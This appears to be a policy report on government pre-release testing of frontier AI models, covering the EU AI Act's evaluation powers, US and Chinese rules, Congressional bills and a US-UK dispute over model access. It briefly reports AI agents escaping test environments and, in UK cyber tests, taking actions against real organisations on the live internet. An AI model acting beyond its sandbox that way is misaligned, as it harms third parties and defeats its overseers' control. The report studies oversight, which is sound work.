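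Anthropic responded publicly by inviting outside researchers to send it jailbreaks for Fable, promising to tell the government quickly about significant ones, and starting to draft a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone could use them in an attack and how hard they are to discover. Based on Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale could make the government's reactions more predictable, but companies would be helping to write the standard officials use to judge them.

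Anthropic resisted less than the theory of inducements predicts. Its quick concession is not surprising, because an AI company has no equivalent of the smugglers who profit from sanctions, and every day offline costs money. Anthropic did resist when the Pentagon asked it to give up limits on surveillance and weapons that it regarded as a matter of principle. Pressure may therefore obtain testing access, which mostly takes time and money, more easily than it obtains a change in a company's principles.

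Libya may be a better guide to the long term. It held out because it had no credible assurance that the pressure would end, and Lutnick's letter gives Anthropic little such assurance. Five months is too short to test Baldwin's prediction that threats reduce later cooperation, especially while the threat remains in place.

### Evidence that could decide the matter

The Congressional Research Service suggested in July that Congress might consider how the suspension affected the industry's compliance. Congress could ask CAISI for the dates, length and depth of each company's tests before and after 12 June. Comparing the two periods might help show whether the suspension had an effect.

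| Evidence | If pressure makes testing work | If pressure makes companies secretive |
|---|---|---|
| Access since June | Companies give more time and deeper access, including ones the government has not targeted | Companies give the minimum that officials request |
| Known weaknesses | Developers have already reported most of the flaws that outsiders later find | Outsiders keep finding flaws that developers knew about and did not report |
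| A company declines a review | Officials respond according to known rules, and other companies continue to take part | Officials punish some refusals and ignore others, and companies hire lawyers before they talk to testers |
| A court or a new government removes the threat | Access shrinks | Companies become more open |

The last comparison would be the most informative. Companies might be giving more access only because their models have become more dangerous or the tests have improved, but those explanations would be much less likely if access fell soon after a court limited the Commerce Department's powers. A count of reported jailbreaks would be less useful to officials, since it could rise just because more people were looking for them.

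Public evidence since June is mixed and comes mostly from the companies. OpenAI submitted Astra for review in September, and Anthropic has given private evaluators deeper access. Neither fits a general move toward secrecy, but a company withholding something from testers would not announce it.

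## Legal duties to let governments test

A law can specify in advance which developers must cooperate, what they must provide and what happens if they refuse. The commerce secretary's letter to Anthropic left these questions open. By December 2026, officials in the European Union could demand access to frontier models sold there, and China required a security assessment and filing for many public AI services. American laws required only reports and private audits, which don't give officials access to models for testing.

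| Law | Main duty | Who examines the model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce risks; give officials access on request | The developer, and the AI Office or its experts if they ask | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| China's generative AI measures | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator | The company, then officials | In force since August 2023 |
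| President Biden's 2023 order | Report test results to the federal government | The developer | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | The developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | The developer | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The developer; a private auditor checks its compliance | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

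### What the European Commission can demand

The strictest duties for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

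*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the Commission's AI Office can use in sequence. The Office can require documents and information, then evaluate the model, and finally order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to assess compliance with the EU AI Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In both cases it must first consult a board of member states' representatives. A request for access must include the reasons for it, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

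The Act mentions access through an API, which lets one program use another, and through other technical means "including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, is much more specific. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, for access to the servers that host it, and for the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. On paper, it can now insist on getting the weights, which companies refused to give Britain. Access can extend to everything that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the testers' work, which British testers had to negotiate.

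The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. To judge their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule protects against bias and does not automatically exclude experts who have had such contracts. It could still shrink an already small pool of testers, because the people with the most practice at testing frontier models often got it by working with developers.

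The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU.

A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus kept the August 2026 start date for these powers. The package postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

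### Whether the powers reach unreleased models

The Commission's legal powers are weakest before a model's release, when test results would be most useful. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but does not exclude tests in real-world conditions.

In October 2026, a Commission official said the exclusion means the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. The official added that the rules do apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the statement and predicts that this broad reading will cause legal disputes. Even on this reading, a developer that keeps an unreleased model securely contained could probably refuse to let the AI Office evaluate it.

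Other rules apply before release. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The AI Office can then start questioning them. The July regulation also allows urgent "interim measures", which can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission can use these only if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

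The Commission might therefore be able to block a release without a clear right to test the model first. It would have to find its evidence elsewhere, such as in the developer's reports, an earlier version already on sale or an employee's complaint.

The Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Developers that sign it must have a safety framework before release, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a system built around pre-market assessments. Signatories also promise to give the AI Office a report on each model's risks by the time the model goes on sale. They must use independent outside evaluators unless an exception applies, such as when the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed. The developer still chooses the evaluator, so the Code makes outside testing before release more likely but doesn't require that a government do it.

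Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that using outside experts to test a very capable model is an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act requires evaluations that include adversarial testing, but the detailed commitment to outside evaluators is in the Code. A company that had not signed the Code could argue that testing by its own staff was enough.

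Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, while Meta has refused (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Christoph notes that the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells other developers to expect more requests for information. The incentive to sign is small, since signing can save a company some paperwork but does not exempt it from the law.

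### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office first used its powers three weeks after they took effect, when it sent developers a written "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the supervisors had been "very cooperative" until then. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of letters. In one, the office asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

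The AI Office then faced a harder case after the break-in at Hugging Face and three similar incidents during Anthropic's tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In November it sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents as the law required but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

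Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not yet announced a compulsory evaluation of any model.

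Four months is a short time, and the AI Office calls informal technical discussions its "first tool of choice". Its restraint could mean that developers cooperate because they know the office can compel them, or that the office is not ready to test. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

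### American reports and audits

President Biden's order of October 2023 came closest to a federal testing duty. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial preparedness, to require reports from companies training very large models. The companies had to describe their training plans, their protections for the model weights and the results of their red-team tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

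The order did not give officials the right to run their own tests. They could have learned of a dangerous ability from a company's reports only if the company had looked for it and found it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule requiring regular reports. He did not need Congress to do this, as he would have if the duty had been set by statute.

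California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to explain, when they release a model, how they assessed its risks. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This reporting duty covers unreleased models, which the EU's evaluation power does not clearly cover, but state officials receive only the company's summary.

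New York's RAISE Act has similar duties and a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require one. An auditor can catch a developer that skips a test it promised in its framework, but a developer that promised only a weak test can pass the audit by carrying out that test properly.

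### China's review before release

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator keeps registries of both algorithms and models, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026).

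A technical standard issued in 2024 describes the assessment. A company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering risks such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It draws a random sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of another set that it should answer.

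Officials can then test the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the regulator was putting questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba, and that the process could take months. Another article of the measures requires companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help.

China requires the kind of government review that the other countries' laws avoid, and Chinese companies have released many models under it, which is some evidence that compulsory review need not stop an industry. The system provides much weaker evidence about safety, because the tests mainly check what a model will say to the public and would not measure whether it could break into a power company's network. The measures also exempt technology that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public, so they have the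 same gap before release as the EU's Act.

### Bills before Congress

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory federal testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and provide code, training data and weights on request. A developer that deployed an advanced system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. S. 5616, a bill introduced in the previous U.S. Congress, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

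Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill in September 2026, as Mills reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026). It would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and impose penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

The proposal negotiated in the most detail relies on private examiners. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It would make CAISI permanent and have it certify "independent verification organizations". Large developers would have to hire one of these organisations and give it "sufficient access to company materials", according to the lawmakers' summary, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. The organisations would report to CAISI.

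The draft paired these duties with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development (Roll Call, 2026). States could still regulate how people use AI but could not require tests before a model's public release (Insurance Journal, 2026).

In July the two lawmakers introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size. All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model. Those with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also need a yearly compliance audit. Those with at least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period would have to retain a licensed verifier.

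If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for renewable periods of 90 days after a full one. The developer could get a hearing and go to court. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic that June provided none of these protections.

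The bill would let the government stop an unreleased model, which the EU can do only in limited circumstances, but would not let it run its own tests first. The secretary would depend on the verifier, the developer's reports or whatever CAISI learned through developers' voluntary cooperation. According to the summary, the verifier would be guaranteed access to "unredacted materials, records, and assessments". If that does not include running the model, the verifier could only audit the company's tests.

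Coverage could also shrink under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

None of these bills had become law by 4 December 2026. They will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless the current Congress passes them first, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s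 worst harms* (2026) predicts some help from Republicans but notes that Trump has objected to anything that might slow the industry.

### Are federal rules and limits on state law an exchange?

The June draft gives AI companies relief from state laws along with new federal duties. This was a bargain between lawmakers rather than with the companies, and Obernolte and Trahan each gave up something to get the other's support. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support limits on state law, according to the legal research group LawAI. Trahan wrote that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to support the bill.

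In Nincic's exchange model, the party that makes the concession can refuse. A developer could not refuse these duties, and it would receive the relief even if it had lobbied against the bill. The states would lose some of their power without agreeing to it. Companies still influence the terms, since lawmakers who want their support have to offer something they value. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether the industry would accept audits, incident reports or protection for whistleblowers in return for a single national rulebook, but does not list access for government testers.

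Relief from state AI laws would have been valuable to companies because they could not count on getting it otherwise. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Even a three-year ban was therefore a reward by Baldwin's definition.

A time limit would also preserve some of the government's leverage. A three-year ban runs out, like the nondurable goods in Nincic's account, so companies that wanted another would have to give Congress a reason to renew it. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI". States could not respond to new dangers during that time, and if the federal rules proved weak, the bargain would leave the public poorly protected.

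The summary of the July bill mentioned no three-year limit, and the bill would block new state duties on audits, transparency and incident reports. In November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, which would remove most of what the industry stood to gain. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, which fits the view that his support depended on limits on state law.

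### The case for and against compulsory testing

The strongest practical argument for a legal duty is that it binds a developer's rivals too. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each developer gained by skipping tests, though both would have been better off if both had accepted them. A legal duty would solve this problem without the government having to pay either developer. A duty in one country would do less to protect a developer from foreign competitors, unless those competitors also wanted to sell there.

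A law also applies to companies that would refuse a request. Meta did not sign the European Code, but the Act still covers it. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would bring in about $67 billion in a year, so the maximum fine of 3% would be about $2 billion. In the example, a test without the pipeline left the developer $50 million worse off. A developer of Anthropic's size would therefore do better to accept the test if it thought refusing carried more than a 2.5% chance of the maximum fine. This assumes that the regulator would act, which the Commission has yet to show.

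The most common objection is delay. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that innovation would "move at the speed of Washington". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, accepted reviews that take "a few days or a few weeks". Carvao responds that Congress should set deadlines, define a narrow class of models and provide a right of appeal. Deadlines work only if testers have enough staff to meet them. If a thorough evaluation took six people 20 business days, 18 of the AI Office's 36 evaluators, working on nothing else, could complete about 35 a year. That might cover the main releases of a few leading developers, but not every update.

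When a law requires approval before release, models have to queue if the government has too few staff, and each day of waiting costs the developer money. The law could let a release go ahead if officials missed their deadline, but then reviews would be weakest in the busiest months. In the European system, officials choose which models to evaluate, and releases don't wait for them. This avoids queues, but it may mean that governments never test most models.

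China's question quotas are clear and easy to audit, but a company can train a model to pass fixed tests like these. A law can avoid this problem by specifying who gets access and letting officials choose the tests, as the July regulation mostly does. Companies would then know less about what to expect, but they would have more reason to accept this if the law protected their secrets and required officials to explain an adverse finding.

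Minimal compliance is harder to prevent by law. A willing company may build special versions of its safeguards for the testers, as OpenAI did for UK AISI. A developer under an order might provide only the model and documents it listed, through lawyers, on the last permitted day. The EU's rule against technical obstacles covers problems such as a slow connection or a low query limit, but it can't make an engineer mention a weakness that nobody asked about. Officials who rely on orders therefore need to know enough to ask for the right things.

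A government can have the legal power to test models and still work with companies on friendly terms. British and American testers have had deeper access than the AI Office has publicly used, but the AI Office has a legal remedy if a company stops cooperating. A government could sensibly ask first and use its power only if refused, as the Commission says it intends to do, though this works only while companies believe that a refusal will lead to an order.

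### Whether voluntary testing leads to law

Voluntary testing can show lawmakers what to put in a law. Companies and testers negotiated over confidential queries, access to weights and employee-level access before these appeared in the European regulation. Work under testing agreements has also trained officials whom a regulator could hire. Voluntary testing can also show what a law should leave out. If Britain had passed a licensing law in 2024, it would have required a judgement on safety that UK AISI did not think it could make.

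But in Europe the law mostly came first. The AI Act was already in force when companies signed the Code, so they were choosing how to comply with it. The Code is therefore not evidence that voluntary promises lead to legislation.

Britain and the United States are better tests of whether voluntary access delays legislation, and the evidence from both suggests that it does. More than three years after companies made their promises to the White House, no federal regulations had replaced those promises. Britain promised legislation in 2024 but still relied on companies' goodwill in September 2026. Voluntary access may have made a law seem less urgent in both countries. However, Congress is slow to regulate most technology, and three states passed laws while the voluntary agreements were in place.

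Voluntary practice may affect what a law contains more than whether it passes. Companies that hire private auditors under the White House Accord will find a federal audit requirement cheap to meet and easy to support. A requirement to admit government testers would cost them more, and they could argue that their auditors already do the job. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight is becoming harder as models grow more powerful. That concern applies equally to auditors who read a company's records and officials who rely on the auditors' reports.

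## When several governments want the same model

A legal duty to admit testers works only if the government imposing it has power over the developer. Most leading developers are American, so American officials can influence which other governments get a model and when. As written, the June 2026 export order against Anthropic covered British government testers as well as ordinary customers.

Governments also want early access for reasons besides safety. A government that gets a strong cyber model first can fix its own systems before others learn of the weaknesses, and it might also learn how to attack other people's systems. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that the American testing centre has refocused its work on national security and that even private evaluators are moving in that direction. Sharing a model with a foreign institute therefore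 begins to look like sharing it with a foreign security service.

Tests can themselves cause harm, which gives a government a reason to care who else is handling a model. In the 2026 incident mentioned earlier, UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs AI agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber filters took the other two. This does not show that British testers are unusually careless, because similar incidents happened in the companies' own tests.

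Executive Order 14409 already gives the US government access first, because its 30-day period runs until a model's release to "other trusted partners". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported in the summer that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval to add partners for their cyber models, although a White House official called participation voluntary. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the administration prefers bilateral deals to multilateral decisions. It predicts that a "trusted partners" scheme limited to certain countries, an idea discussed at the G7, would make other countries more afraid of being left behind.

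### The dispute of autumn 2026

Until that autumn, Britain was usually among the first to get access. In a House of Lords debate in June, a minister said that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's record.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the *Financial Times* then reported that UK AISI had not received the model before release, although comparable American organisations had. The newspaper called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. This can only be true of the period since early testing became routine, because several developers did the same in 2024.

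On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appears in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. In June that office and the president's science office had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

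The senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the official also explained that the developers are American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Britain's early access to Fable in June seems to contradict this policy, but would be consistent with it if American agencies tested Fable first. Outsiders cannot check the policy against the August framework because the framework is unpublished.

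Anthropic appeared to comply, announcing that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to other domestic and international partners as soon as possible. Anthropic declined to comment on the request, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarised Politico's story. OpenAI did not comment either. Mythos 5.1 is the only withheld model named in these reports.

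The dates leave some doubt about why Anthropic withheld the model. It launched on 1 September, more than three weeks before Politico's story, so either the White House had made its request by the end of August or Anthropic acted without being asked. After the June suspension, Anthropic might well have guessed what officials wanted. The Russian newspaper Kommersant dates the request to late September and says that Anthropic then restricted British access, but that order of events does not fit the launch date.

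The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the newspaper's explanation that lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, led to the reversal. According to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, developers could now give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented. The reported change removed an obstacle but did not require any developer to share a model, and these accounts do not establish whether American agencies still get access first.

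### British tests of the Astra models

OpenAI voluntarily gave UK AISI access to its GPT-6 Astra model, and the institute tested it before its public release in September, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter. He also acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. It is less certain whether the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before the first users had it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company initially gave the model to a limited set of organisations and opened it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

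OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the American review, so a developer could satisfy both governments before a launch, at least when neither government objected to the other.

It is less clear whether UK AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. OpenAI released the model in November, and UK AISI published results on 1 December. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so Britain was still getting versions that ordinary customers could not buy.

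Zero Energy is UK AISI's hardest cyber range and has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error started the models further inside the network than the researchers intended, though without login credentials.

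These results help explain why Washington might want access to such a model first. They also suggest that OpenAI's cooperation with Britain continued despite the dispute. They do not show whether Anthropic's did, because UK AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on this range and expected to test other developers' models later.

### What Britain can offer

Britain hosts few of the leading developers, so it cannot threaten them with anything like the American export controls. Its main asset is the skill of UK AISI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that the institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. He called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". The institute built its harder cyber ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and a developer would struggle to buy the same combination of skilled staff and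 government knowledge from a private evaluator.

Britain is also a customer. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the government signed an agreement with Anthropic in February 2025 to help transform public services. The agreement might have made Anthropic more willing to give British testers access to its models, but there is no public evidence that the government made either the agreement or the access conditional on the other. Anthropic had already let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

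A third attraction of working with UK AISI is that a company may get a say in global AI principles. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, plans to make AI a main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the country to be an "honest broker" for a single set of such principles. Britain could also lose access to models because of this ambition, since President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

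None of this outweighs much American pressure. In the earlier invented example, the findings and publicity from a test were worth $15 million to the developer, and an 18-day suspension cost it $360 million. If giving Britain a model before Washington approved raised the chance of a suspension by more than about four percentage points, the developer would lose money on average, even if the British test caused no delay.

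Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, concluded that any UK strategy relying on UK AISI for more than two years "is unserious". McBride argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal counts against the strongest version of this view, because a minister with no power over the companies apparently got the policy changed within weeks. But Britain regained access by persuading the White House, which could change its mind again.

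Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded instead that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could penalise a developer that sold an untested model in Britain. Such a law would have had little effect on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

### The European Union and Mythos

The EU had less early access than Britain, although its powers were much stronger on paper. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but the model had already been released in June. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that ENISA still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

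The AI Act's powers belong to the European Commission, and ENISA got its access through negotiation. If the Commission had tried to use those powers to get Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could have argued that a model reserved for American organisations was not on the European market. American export controls could create a worse problem. If Washington required a licence and refused to grant it, a developer that received a European request would have to break American law or risk a European fine. The Commission has not yet forced any company into that position.

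### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants on 9 November, in person and by video, to discuss the security risks of AI. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it. Japan's prime minister, the US Treasury secretary and Burnham took part, but their countries did not sign. The EU had no official representative there.

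*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and did not say who decides when it is appropriate. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text is too weak. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes a plan for a common framework for evaluating risks that would draw on the existing international network of government testing bodies. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. Developers also agreed to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models. As with the White House commitments of 2023, they could meet this commitment by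 hiring a private evaluator.

At the meeting, Burnham and Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, offered cooperation that gave no one a model to test. Burnham offered UK AISI's expertise, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Takaichi supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

### Joint tests and shared results

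Joint tests like those Britain and the United States ran in 2024 can reduce the burden on a developer, which matters more as other governments ask for access. In the invented example, each delay costs $60 million and each separate grant of access adds $5 million in leak risk, which gives a rough idea of the savings.

| Arrangement for two governments | Developer's expected cost | Difficulty for the second government |
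|---|---|---|
| One after the other | $130 million | Its tests come late, or the developer drops them |
| Separate tests at the same time | $70 million | It has to negotiate its own access |
| One joint test | $65 million | It has to agree on tests and security rules |
| One government tests and shares its findings | $65 million | It learns only what the other discloses |

Most of the saving comes from governments testing at the same time. A rule that American agencies must finish first is therefore expensive for a developer that also wants British tests before launch, and the easiest way to avoid that cost is to skip the British tests. The figure for joint testing is probably a little low, because a second team means more people who could leak something.

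Governments could instead share findings, which sounds simpler. When the company Scale AI became an evaluator for the American institute, it proposed that developers could test a model once and pass the results to a network of institutes "if desired" (Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*). Letting the developer decide whether to share protects its secrets, but also lets it withhold an embarrassing result from other governments.

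A single test can also mislead. In 2024, o1 led the comparison models on the American cybersecurity tests but not on the British ones, so a government's impression of the model would have depended on which results it read. The setup error in Zero Energy is another reason to have a second team check the work.

Confidentiality is the hardest part of sharing test results. The most useful findings are often working attacks, such as a prompt that defeats a filter or code that exploits a widely used program, and a public repository has to leave these out. Governments could exchange them through classified channels, but the developer may have shared its secrets with only one government, and the tests may include intelligence that the testing government cannot pass on. An intelligence agency that wants to exploit a newly discovered flaw also has a reason not to disclose it, even to an ally whose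 hospitals run the same software.

The two governments could divide the work instead. The American order concerns cyber capability, so UK AISI could test a model's biological risks and safeguards during the American review. It could then run its cyber tests after American agencies had warned the makers of any vulnerable software. This would meet the White House's stated concern only if the developer kept the cyber filters on during the first stage and those filters worked.

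## What testers receive and whether they can use it

Dividing tests between two governments works only if each gets enough access to finish its share. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the think tank RUSI, found that developers and evaluators have no common definition of enough access. A developer can therefore keep to a signed agreement and still give testers too little access to support a firm conclusion. An institute that is offered better access may lack the staff to use it.

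### Depth and time

The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, had limited access to OpenAI's GPT-4 when it tested the model before its release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats a caveat that the researchers still needed to test the final version and do their own fine-tuning before they could reliably judge the launched model's dangerous abilities. METR has since described its early tests for companies as informal pilots and called for formal commitments on access.

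UK AISI reached a similar view after its first year. It asked companies for a helpful-only version alongside the one they planned to release, and for the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model. Comparing the two versions shows how much protection the refusals add. Switching off one filter at a time shows which filters matter most. Fine-tuning gives some idea of what a thief could do with a stolen copy by training it further.

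Testers with deep access can still make errors. UK AISI adjusts its prompts and software to bring out a model's best performance. It does this on separate tasks from the ones it scores, because otherwise the scores would be too high. It also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between kinds of cyber task, so a low score on one kind is weak evidence about the others. For AI agents, testers need a record of every step. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that an agent could book the right flight but make a huge mistake along the way, which a check of the booking would miss.

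The time available limits how much testers can conclude from a failure. In the o1 test, the model had ten attempts at each American cybersecurity challenge. If the attempts are independent, a model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to show that the rate was below 1%. Even 1% may be too high for an attack that a criminal can try thousands of times.

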